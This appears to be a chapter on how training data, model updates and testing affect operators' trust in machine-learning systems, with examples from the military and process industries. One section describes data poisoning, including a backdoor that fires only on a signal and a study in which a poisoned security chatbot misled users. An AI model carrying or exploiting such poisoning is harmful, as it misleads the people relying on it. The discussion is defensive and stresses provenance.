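The advice to inspect both the training data and the design is the same whether or not "design" includes the data. An engineer might say that it does, because choosing the data is a design decision, and object that contrasting the two makes no sense. The advice would then be to inspect the whole design, including the data.

There are still practical reasons to treat training data and design separately. The people who write the training code often did not collect the data, and the data contain patterns that nobody chose. Data and programmers can also vary independently. *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* relied on this in a field experiment in which machine learning programmers were asked to predict people's mathematics scores, with one group given a representative training sample and another a skewed one. Someone who reviewed only the code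 would miss the difference between the samples.

Fixed automation also depends on data. If the stored map used by Auto-GCAS on the F-16 shows a hill 50 metres too low, the aircraft may pull up too late there, however good the rules are. But a surveyor can check the hill's height and correct the map there without affecting the rest of it. In a trained model, a batch of bad examples can shift parameters that the model uses for every image, and nobody can then locate the error.

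### Whether testing makes the origin of the data irrelevant

Testers can judge a system by its measured behaviour, without considering where that behaviour came from, if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. An airline similarly judges a pilot by how she flies, not by which textbooks she used.

The images used to test a system often differ from those it encounters in use. For example, a classifier might be right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in smoke. If 10% of the test images contain smoke, its score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5%. On a battlefield or at a fire where 70% of the images contain smoke, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60, or 70.5%. Errors rise from 85 to 295 per thousand images, even though the system hasn't changed. An operator whose trust is based on the test score will then trust the system too much.

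If *s* is the share of images with smoke, the accuracy is 95 − 35*s* per cent. A commander or a fire chief can work out the figure for the conditions that day if the test report gives the 95% and the 60% separately, but not if it gives only 91.5%. Testers will separate the results in this way only if they suspect that smoke matters, and the training data can give them reason to suspect it. If only 2% of the training images contain smoke, the testers should probably collect smoky images to test on, and more than a handful, because a small sample would make the 60% figure unreliable.

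So knowing the training data helps testers decide what to test. This knowledge matters even more when somebody has tampered with the data, or when the test images come from the same source as the training images and so share any peculiarities of that source. In both cases a system can pass a very large test and still fail in use.

### The Air Force targeting test

In the smoke example, distribution shift changes only how often each condition occurs, and testers had already measured the system in both conditions. A system may also encounter conditions that its training data barely cover or leave out, and then nobody can calculate its performance from earlier scores.

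An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program seems to have failed in this way. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked up the story that December. The program first received data from a sensor that was searching for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet its confidence was 90%.

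Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. Training adjusts these scores to fit the training images, but ordinary training does not ensure that they fall when an image is unlike any of those. The Air Force program's scores implied that about 90 percent of its answers were right, but only 25 percent were. Engineers often suggest showing such scores to operators so that they can adjust their trust case by case. In this case, showing the scores would have encouraged operators to overtrust the program when they most needed a warning.

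Simpson attributed the fault to the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, similarly says that systems in general become brittle when their data contain too many images of one kind and too few from other angles, distances or conditions.

The case is weak evidence, though. It rests on one official's remarks, with no published count of images and no exact score for the good conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which of them lowered the accuracy. In a summary published during the 2026 war with Iran, Military Times added to the story by attributing the 25% accuracy to "real conditions", although Simpson had described an experiment with two sensors and had not mentioned any use in the field.

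The process industries have the same problem with coverage. If the weld-inspection model was trained only on images of carbon steel and the factory begins to weld stainless steel, the new images may differ in ways that affect the model but that a human inspector would barely notice. Unlike an air force, the factory knows in advance that the steel will change and can collect new images before it does.

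### Shortcuts, and the network that may never have looked for tanks

A model may also score well for the wrong reason. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Suppose inspectors at the pipe factory stick a small lead arrow beside each bad weld and take a second X-ray for the file. If the factory trains its model on images from that file, the model can do very well by finding arrows. It will also do well on test images from the same file, since they have arrows too. It will be useless on the first X-ray of a new weld, because no inspector has placed an arrow there yet.

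Writers on AI usually illustrate shortcuts with a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

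*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions of the tank story, concludes that it probably never happened. In some versions the tanks appeared on the sunny days. The photographs may be of American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cut-outs, and the story is set anywhere from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody cites a report of the project. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published an influential version in 1992 and called it a legend.

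The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. A project from that period, by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at the company Philco-Ford, recognised tanks in aerial photographs. According to Kanal, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The researchers also removed differences in overall brightness from their images, so their system probably could not have made the famous mistake. The essay's claim that Fredkin heard a talk on this project is an inference from circumstantial evidence.

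The story still circulates. The AI Incident Database has an incident named "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and *Report 422*, filed under it, is a copy of the essay that debunks the story.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites better-documented examples. Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to recognise cars in one well-known collection of images, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on cars from another. In a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, an older kind of classifier identified horses partly by the copyright watermark on the photographs. A newer neural network given the same images used the horse itself, though it may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

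The essay's conclusion is fairly relaxed, because accuracy dropped between collections but did not collapse, and because modern networks usually train first on over a million varied images, where a crude shortcut such as brightness is unlikely to work. This seems right for ordinary photographs but is less reassuring for defence, where almost every picture of an enemy missile may come from a few satellites and every picture of a friendly one from the army's own cameras. A network that can already detect edges and shapes well could still learn to tell the cameras apart rather than the missiles, because doing so would classify nearly every training example correctly.

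### Wrong labels

Models learn from whatever labels people give them, including wrong ones. If tired inspectors mislabel 5% of the welds at random, a model trained on thousands of images may still learn roughly the right rule, since the errors follow no pattern. Consistent errors are worse. If the inspectors cannot see hairline cracks on their old screens and always pass welds that have them, the model will learn to pass those welds too. If the same inspectors labelled the test images, the test will count each of these misses as a correct answer.

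Armed forces take many of their labels from intelligence records, which go out of date. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The article also reports that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible, and that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead describes ageing target databases, in which the military missed a note that the building was a school.

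None of this shows that a model had learned from a wrong label. If the database account is right, the error would have been just as dangerous with human planners and no AI. But records like these are also an obvious source of training labels, and a model trained on them could repeat an old mistake at buildings that no analyst had recorded incorrectly.

### Deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves badly. An attacker might change labels, add misleading examples, or arrange for the model to work normally except when a particular signal is present. Spoofing gives an unaltered model misleading input during use, as when someone puts tape on a road sign.

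An enemy who knows that an army trains its models on drone footage could park decoys where the drones will film them. At a chemical plant, a contractor with access to the archive could relabel the vibrations recorded before past pump failures as normal running, and a model trained on that data to predict failures would then give no warning. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported experts' warnings that more battlefield data gives attackers more places to interfere and that the Pentagon had not yet prepared for this.

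Ordinary testing is a poor defence against a hidden signal, because the system behaves well on every test case that lacks the signal. A better defence is provenance, a record of where the data came from and who has handled or changed them. Provenance cannot prove that data are clean, since a trusted supplier can be careless or hostile. But it limits how many people could have tampered with the data and lets investigators find every model trained on a bad batch.

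If poisoned data get through, the user has to notice the bad advice. Lit and colleagues tested whether people would, using the two versions of their security chatbot. They told 15 people that the study was a trial of a new assistant for setting up a work laptop. Each person did five tasks with it, and for the last two the researchers secretly switched to the version with bad training data. Eight people followed all of its bad advice and four followed some of it.

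Participants were most suspicious when the system's advice contradicted something they knew, such as advice to leave the screen unlocked. Most accepted its advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the false reason (one program might catch what another missed) agreed with what they already believed. The experiment was small, and participants had no internet access to check the advice. They had also just received good advice three times, which makes the study more realistic, since an attacker would want users to trust the system first. A trained plant operator would probably catch more errors in her own field, but a careful attacker would choose errors that sound plausible to her.

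### Why the most important events are missing

All of these problems are worse when data are scarce, and in high-hazard work data are scarcest for the events that matter most. Defense One notes that a self-driving car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but an air force cannot do this with Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles. The air force may have huge quantities of overhead imagery and almost nothing else, because nobody had a use for other views when the imagery was collected.

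Combat also interferes with data collection because it is harsh, changeable and adversarial, according to the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR in its summary of *Known Unknowns*, a report Holland Michel (2021) wrote for it. Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems will not always perform in war as they did in tests, and will fail in ways that nobody can anticipate. He probably overstates how unforeseeable the failures are, since anyone who knew that the Air Force program had learned from oblique images could have predicted trouble with overhead ones. His claim applies better to new enemy tactics, which past data could not contain.

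Industry has plenty of data about normal operation. Suppose a certain type of plant has, on average, one runaway reaction per thousand years of operation, and fifty such plants pool ten years of records. If one sensor at each plant records the temperature every second, the pool would hold nearly 16 billion readings. But those readings would cover only 500 years of operation, so more likely than not they would include no runaway. Near misses would be more common, but most of those records end with an operator stepping in, so a model cannot learn from them what would have happened otherwise.

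Engineers can partly fill the gap with synthetic data, which are artificial examples that they generate from real data or from a simulator. This should work well for variation that they understand, such as a known missile seen from a new angle or a known pump failing at a different speed. But a simulator of a major accident relies on its builders' assumptions about how such accidents unfold. A model trained on it may handle the simulated accident perfectly but have learned nothing about a valve that sticks in a way the builders didn't think of.

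### Whether people trust a system more after seeing its data

If trust should depend on training data, one obvious step is to show users that data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested how doing so affects trust. They recruited participants online in July 2022, paid them $1.50 each and kept 430 after removing incomplete and inattentive responses. Participants saw a mock-up website, with no AI behind it, for an "Emotion Reader AI" that supposedly recognised facial expressions.

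The experiment varied three things. Half the participants saw a sample of training images of happy and sad faces that were all labelled correctly, and the other half saw a sample with only 50% of the labels correct. The researchers also varied the apparent source of the labels. Some participants watched a crowd worker label images, some saw a labelling feature they could not use, and others labelled images themselves, either by invitation or because they had to. Finally, some participants saw no results from the system, some saw it classify four faces correctly, and others saw it classify both white faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly.

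Participants rated their trust on scales from 1 to 7. Correct labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by 3.15 points. Chen and Sundar estimated that this increase in turn raised belief in the system's competence ("cognitive trust") by 0.66 points, emotional trust by 1.46, and willingness to act on the system's output ("behavioural trust") by 1.97. The source of the labels made no significant difference.

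Good data stopped helping cognitive trust once participants had seen biased results, as the average ratings show:

| Perceived credibility of the data | No results shown | Correct results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

That looks like sensible calibration, but the other two kinds of trust did not show the same pattern. Even after seeing the system fail on every Black face, participants who thought the data credible reported more emotional trust and more willingness to take the system's advice. Chen and Sundar warn that showing good data can therefore encourage automation bias. Participants may also have dismissed two errors out of four as a fluke.

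Conditions on this website were very different from those in a control room. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the study assessed "behavioural trust" by questionnaire, so it did not measure reliance. It also compared perfectly labelled data with data in which half the labels were wrong, a far cruder contrast than an operator would face. The researchers ask whether 90% accuracy would be enough to make data seem credible.

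Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang tested whether people can spot a flaw in training data when nobody points it out. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments with 769 people in total. In one, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a model could have learned to use race to identify emotion. Most participants noticed nothing wrong. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, they generally became suspicious only when the system's results were biased. Black participants were more likely to notice, particularly when Black faces represented unhappiness.

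This is the same mistake as in the tank story, but here it was visible on the screen, and most people still missed it. An experienced weld inspector might well notice arrows beside all the bad welds. But an operator who waits for bad results, as most participants did, will discover the flaw only after an accident.

### What an operator needs to know about the data

A sample of images is therefore not enough, and someone who has studied the data should describe its weaknesses in writing. Chen and Sundar point to several proposals for documenting training data, including datasheets for data sets, dataset "nutrition labels" and CrowdWorkSheets, which record how people did the labelling. These documents suit people who build and assess models. An operator on shift needs a much shorter one about the decisions she has to make. For a classifier that identifies missiles, it might contain the following,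 if the vendor will disclose it.

| Entry in the record | Invented example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, dates and sensors | Satellite images from overhead, 2021 to 2025 | Treat results from a low-flying drone as untested |
| Conditions with few or no examples | Smoke in 2% of images, no snow | Ask for a second source in smoke or snow |
| Accuracy in each condition | 95% in clear air, 60% in smoke | Work out the accuracy for the day's conditions |
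| Labelling rule and labellers | Two analysts per image; inflatable decoys count as missiles | Avoid taking "missile" to mean a real one |
| Known or suspected shortcuts | Most launchers stood on concrete | Look again when a launcher is reported on concrete |
| Synthetic data | A third of the images, all of known missile types | Expect less with a new type |
| Provenance and version | Names of suppliers, date of last change | Check whether a warning about bad data applies |

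During a shift, the entry on accuracy is probably the most useful and the one on provenance the least. Provenance mainly helps the organisation trace the problem when a supplier reports a bad batch. Some entries should also appear on the screen when they apply, because nobody will open a document during an attack. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph on AI for commanders, also says systems should make uncertainty visible to their users.

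How much trust such a record can justify depends on the system's task. Pfaff lists careful data curation, validation, robustness and expert oversight among the usual grounds for trust, but argues that they help least when a system produces plans or predicts an enemy's intentions. An operator can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor image. But if a planning system recommends an attack through a valley, she cannot know beforehand whether the attack will work, and even a defeat would not prove the advice wrong, because every other plan might have been worse.

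## What happens to trust when the system changes

An operator who works with a model learns, for instance, which of its answers she can accept at a glance and which she should check. These lessons, like a record of the model's training data, apply to one version of the model. When engineers replace it, some of the lessons may become wrong, even if the new model is more accurate.

### How a more accurate model can let more errors through

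Suppose a refinery has a model that labels alarms as genuine or spurious. Out of 1,000 alarms, it has labelled 950 correctly, including all 100 that came from the compressors. The operators have noticed this, so they accept the model's labels for compressor alarms and check the other 900 themselves, which catches all 50 errors.

Engineers then install a retrained model. It is right about 980 alarms in 1,000, but its 20 errors all concern compressors.

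| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms labelled correctly | 950 | 980 | 980 |
| Alarms the operators check | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| Errors they catch | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Errors they miss | 0 | 20 | 0 |

After the update, operators who keep their old habits check 900 alarms that the model now labels correctly, and miss all 20 errors. If they knew where the errors had moved, they could catch all 20 by checking only 100 alarms.

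They could discover the change from experience, but only slowly, because they don't check the labels that have gone wrong. Even if one of them happens to check five compressor alarms, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that all five labels are right. If no check finds an error, the first sign of trouble may be a compressor that fails after the model has labelled its alarm spurious.

### The compatibility score

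Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this problem. In their example, a doctor uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients.

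The idea comes from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if it still works with older programs. Bansal and colleagues apply the term to what users believe about a model. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no errors on cases the earlier version got right. At the refinery, the old model got 950 alarms right and the new one gets 20 of those wrong, so *C* is 930/950, or about 0.98.

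This is the lowest score the update could have, even though it sounds reassuring. The new model makes 20 errors in 1,000, all on alarms that the old model labelled correctly. In general, if the old model's accuracy is *a* and the new model's error rate is *e*, the score cannot fall below 1 − *e*/*a*. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but by their formula that is true only if the new model gets wrong everything the old one got right. When both models are accurate, a harmless update and the worst possible one will have similar scores.

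Another definition in the same paper is more useful here. An update is "locally compatible" with a user's beliefs if the new model is right in every case where the user trusted the old model and it was right. The refinery operators trusted the old model on 100 compressor alarms, and the new model gets 80 of them right, so the score on those alarms alone is 0.80, which should worry whoever approves the change.

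Bansal and colleagues suggest the broader score because developers with many users may find it too hard to track what each user believes. This may be easier in a control room. If site procedures specify which of the model's outputs need a second check, engineers can use them to identify where the crew relies on the model and count the new errors there.

Repeated updates can also keep changing the errors that operators have to learn. Suppose the refinery retrains its model every month, and each version makes 20 errors in 1,000, each time in a different class of alarm. Each new version would score about 0.98 against the one before it. The record would look steady all year, even though the operators would have to learn twelve different patterns of error.

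### An experiment with a changing assistant

To test whether incompatible updates hurt performance, Bansal and colleagues built an online game and hired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to play it. Each worker judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers could not become good at judging the objects, but they could learn the rule behind Marvin's errors. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square.

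For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always found the right answer but earned nothing. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning when to trust it.

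The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers updated Marvin and its accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, its errors still followed the old rule. Others got a compatible update, after which Marvin made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares. The rest got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right.

Workers with the compatible update did better than workers whose assistant, Marvin, never changed. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have without an update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their results dropped after the change and levelled out again as they learned the new pattern.

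In the worst case, an update that improves Marvin can cut a worker's income by more than 90%. A worker who knew exactly where the original Marvin failed would earn 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 cents per object. If all the errors after the update fall on objects she has learned to accept, and she keeps her old habits, she will accept a right answer for 65% of objects and a wrong one for 15%. She will then earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per object.

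The game made relearning fairly easy. Workers immediately saw the result of every decision, including decisions to accept, so they could learn from each mistake. Refinery operators get no such feedback on alarms they leave unchecked. In a fuller version of the study, Bansal and colleagues also found that people learn a pattern of errors more easily if it involves few features and has no random exceptions. Real models rarely fail in such simple patterns, so a crew's knowledge of a model's weaknesses is probably rougher than a good player's. The crew would then lose less precise knowledge when an update changed those weaknesses, but would also find the change harder to notice.

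### How often retraining produces incompatible updates

The researchers chose the updates in the game themselves, so they also simulated what ordinary retraining does on three prediction tasks: whether a convict will commit another crime, whether a borrower will fail to repay a loan, and whether a patient will die in hospital. For each task they trained a model on 200 examples, trained a replacement on 5,000, and compared the two. They repeated this 500 times with logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) and 500 times with a small neural network.

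| Task | Compatibility score, logistic regression | Compatibility score, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat offending | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Unpaid loans | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

In every comparison, the new model was better on average at ranking cases by risk, the researchers' measure of performance. But in the worst comparison, it got wrong 60% of the cases the old model had got right.

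A score of 0.40 is probably not typical of high-hazard systems. A replacement at least as accurate as the old model can score that low only if the old model was right on 62.5% of cases or fewer. Few plants would install a model that inaccurate, and few updates would increase the training data 25-fold. The experiment still shows that a model can perform better than the old one without being compatible with it, and even an accurate model can cause harm if it makes a few new errors in the wrong place.

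These results have a simple cause. The old model plays no part in ordinary training, so two models may reach similar accuracy by getting different cases right. Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to bring the old model in. Ordinary training minimises a quantity called the loss, *L*, which is larger the more confident the model is in wrong answers. They minimise this instead:

*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

*D* equals *L* on examples the old model got right, and zero on the rest. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily new errors count. If λ is 4, an error on an example the old model got right counts five times as much as an equally confident error on one it got wrong.

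One drawback of compatibility is lower accuracy. When the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, which pushed it to copy the old one's mistakes as well.

The refinery might willingly accept this loss of accuracy. Suppose that retraining with the penalty produced a model that was right about 970 alarms, with all 30 errors outside the compressors. That is 10 fewer than the version that scored 980, but operators with their old habits would catch every error. They would still have to check 900 alarms, though, and a less compatible update could have saved them some of that work. If engineers can tell every shift of operators where the errors have moved, and be sure that they will act on it, the model with 980 correct labels is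 the better choice.

These experiments date from 2019 and used small models, so they don't establish how well the penalty works on models with billions of parameters. The penalty also can't preserve correct answers on cases missing from the training data, including most rare emergencies. Engineers who retest an update can still list its new errors by class, whether or not they used the penalty.

### Why people lose confidence in software that errs

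Incompatible updates are dangerous because people keep relying on a model where they shouldn't. Psychologists have mostly studied the opposite problem, in which people reject software that would help them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this problem in *Algorithm Aversion*.

In one experiment, participants played the part of a university admissions officer and used data from real applications to predict how well business students had done. They could also use predictions from a statistical model. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

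In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model was more accurate than the participants, but people who had watched it work were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who dismisses her own bad choice of route but stops using a satnav that makes the same choice.

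Treating a machine's mistake differently from a person's makes some sense. Fixed automation that fails in a certain situation will fail there again until someone rewrites it, while a person may learn from the failure. This doesn't justify choosing a worse forecaster, but it suggests people might be more forgiving of software that learns.

### Evidence that visible learning raises reliance

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this idea with 452 online workers, who imagined managing a call centre. They had to forecast a day's calls from information such as the date, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. They practised for eight rounds and then made a ninth forecast that affected their pay.

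All participants received advice on the ninth forecast, either from an "industry expert" or from "prediction software". Some had no adviser during practice, so they knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy. The others saw the adviser's forecast and the true number of calls in every practice round. The adviser's error stayed near 5.5% for some of these participants, while for the rest it fell steadily from 12%. Both versions had an error of 4.5% in the last practice round, but the improving adviser had a higher average error over the eight rounds, at 6.3%.

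In the ninth round, participants made a forecast, saw the advice and could then revise their forecast. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice. Someone who first forecast 5,000 calls, saw advice of 6,000 and settled on 5,600 gave the advice a weight of 60%.

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen, not improving | Seen, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
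| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People gave software much less weight after watching it make errors without improving. If it improved, they gave it about as much weight as they gave a human. The difference between improving and non-improving software was statistically significant, but the difference between non-improving software and a non-improving human was only marginally significant.

*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. The participants, again online workers, read about a system's performance instead of watching it. The tasks included assessing personality, finding romantic partners and judging art.

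Participants generally thought humans more capable of learning than algorithms. In a study of personality assessments, 26.7% chose an algorithm over a psychologist when they knew nothing about its record. When its record showed 80% accuracy, 50.5% chose it. When the record showed accuracy rising from 60% to 70% to 80% over a year, 66.3% did.

In another study, the name alone affected whether participants relied on software. They could rate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave the rating to software, knowing only what it was called. The share who left it to the software was 43.6% when the researchers called it an "algorithm" and 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm".

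### When the extra reliance is justified

Berger and colleagues designed their experiment so that the improving software had no advantage in its overall record or its final round. Over the last four rounds, however, its errors averaged about 4.8%, while the other version's averaged more than 5%. Participants who expected the next forecast to resemble the last few had good reason to prefer the improving software.

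The participants still seem to have overreacted. If two forecasters have no bias and make independent errors, the best way to combine their forecasts is to weight each in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. People's own errors averaged 5.5% in a pretest, so the improving software should have received a weight of about 57% and the other version about 50%, a difference of 7 percentage points. The weights participants actually gave differed by almost 24 points. This calculation is rough, since both forecasters worked from the same information and their errors were probably related. But it suggests that participants slightly overtrusted the software that improved and undertrusted the version that didn't.

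The personality study by Reich and colleagues has a similar complication. Participants read that the algorithm had been 60% correct in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year. Taken literally, these are running totals, so if the algorithm made assessments at a steady rate, it must have been 80% correct in months four to six and 90% in the second half of the year. Participants who worked this out were choosing a more accurate system than the 80% figure suggested. A later study about art avoided the problem by giving separate figures for each year, and found a modest effect. The average preference rose from 41 to 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no preference between the algorithm and a human curator.

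The name "machine learning" is not a good reason to trust a system more. It describes how engineers made the system and does not mean that the system works well or is still learning. An operator who forgives a frozen model's mistake because she expects it to learn is relying on an improvement that may never happen.

Past improvement is also a weak guide to future improvement. In the call-centre study, the software's error fell by more than four percentage points between the first and second rounds, but by only about 0.1 between the last two. The software never got worse during the study, but the researchers note that real systems may do so for a time while they learn.

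The most serious difficulty is that an overall figure can improve while a particular kind of error becomes more common. Berger and colleagues suggest that companies show users how a system's performance has improved, for instance in periodic reports. At the refinery, such a report would show that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98%. Operators would have reason to trust the model more in general, but they should now trust it less on compressors. Unless the report also gave figures for each class of alarm, it would encourage them to overtrust the model on compressors.

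Seeing a system learn can justify relying on it more if people have measured the improvement on the kind of case they face and the improved version is the one in use. But a system that keeps learning in service may have changed by the time anyone reads the measurements.

### Users who correct the system

Some systems learn from their users' corrections. A weld inspector might reject the model's label, mark the crack it missed, and expect the next version to do better. Correcting the model gives her some influence over the system, and she could also learn where it fails.

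*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes conflicting results from earlier research. People are more willing to use imperfect software when they can adjust its output even slightly. But they can become more frustrated when their corrections seem to have no effect than when they cannot correct the software at all. In a 2020 study by the same team, people who corrected a system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy.

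The 2026 paper reports three more experiments, all using a system that was right 80% of the time throughout. In one, 107 online workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which software had tried to find human faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their answers between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so, but the system never changed.

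According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and estimates of accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in their estimates of its accuracy fell just short of significance. Two of the experiment's four groups also came from the 2020 study, so it is not an independent confirmation. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured.

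Participants in all groups estimated accuracy to be lower in the last round than in the first. In the other two experiments, participants made the opposite mistake. Software classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. Both the 144 online workers and the 94 students thought it became more accurate over three rounds, though its accuracy stayed at 80%. They thought so even when the researchers had given them no reason to expect a change.

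Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback explains the difference. A missed face is an obvious mistake, and correcting it makes people remember it. Which five words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion, and people may have come to agree with the software's choices as they thought about them. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the highlighted words worked as an explanation of the software's decision, while the boxes around faces hardly did.

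For learning systems, the more important finding may be how badly people judged change. They saw decline or improvement where there was none. In the 2020 study, the researchers made the system better, made it worse or left it unchanged over the three rounds, and people's responses did not differ significantly. In a round of 30 images, software that is 80% accurate gets 24 right and software that is 85% accurate gets 25 or 26, a difference nobody could reliably notice by eye. The call-centre participants had an easier task, since they saw the error shrink to well under half its original size.

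A weld inspector may be mistaken when she says that the model has improved or got worse since she began correcting it. Her corrections are still useful as training data, and her reports may point to a new kind of error, but engineers need to measure the change in accuracy themselves.

### What these experiments show about trained crews

None of these experiments tested trained crews. The participants were online workers, students and people recruited by a university laboratory, and they had little at stake. In the laboratory studies, they could earn a bonus of up to $10 for accurate forecasts. Reich and colleagues found no difference between lower and higher stakes, but the higher stakes were a chance of receiving a poster.

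The finding about incompatible updates seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends on what people can know as well as on their attitudes. Even if the refinery operators are well trained, they cannot know that the errors have moved to the compressors until someone tells them or they come across one. But they have an advantage over the players in Bansal and colleagues' game, who could judge an object for themselves only by pressing "compute". An experienced operator who knows how a failing compressor behaves may see that a label is wrong, but only if she looks, and she will have learned not to look after a year of correct labels.

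An operator also gets less practice than the game's players did. After the update in the game, Marvin was wrong on about 11 of the remaining 75 objects, and players could learn from each error. If an operator handles 100 alarms a month and the model mislabels 2% of them, she will encounter about two errors before the next monthly version arrives, too few to reveal a pattern. The more accurate a model is and the more often engineers replace it, the less its users can learn about each version from experience.

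It is harder to say whether visible learning would increase a crew's reliance. Berger and colleagues cite research in which experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study in which people with more knowledge of the subject used a formula less and made worse predictions as a result. These findings suggest crews might respond less to a rising accuracy figure than online workers do, or might want to see it for longer before relying on the system. Their employer's procedures may also require them to follow the model's labels, which would leave them little chance to act on their trust.

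The experiments lasted minutes, while F-16 pilots took about three years to reach high trust in their ground collision avoidance system. A crew that works with a learning system for that long might go through dozens of updates, and its trust might rise and fall several times, which a single questionnaire would miss. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, notes that existing scales treat trust as static, although learning systems keep changing, and cites earlier researchers' advice to measure it repeatedly. It would be sensible to measure a crew's trust before and after each update, and also to count the system's errors that the crew misses, since people can report the same trust in two versions that fail in different places.

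## How much testing is needed before relying on a system

Suppose the refinery installs a new version of its alarm model, and the model labels the next 100 alarms correctly. A model that mislabels one alarm in 50 would still do this about 13% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence of reliability than the operators will probably think. Anyone who has to approve a system for high-hazard work faces the same problem with much larger numbers.

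### What a failure-free record shows

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails on one demand, meaning one occasion when it has to act. If the demands are independent, the system passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any system with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

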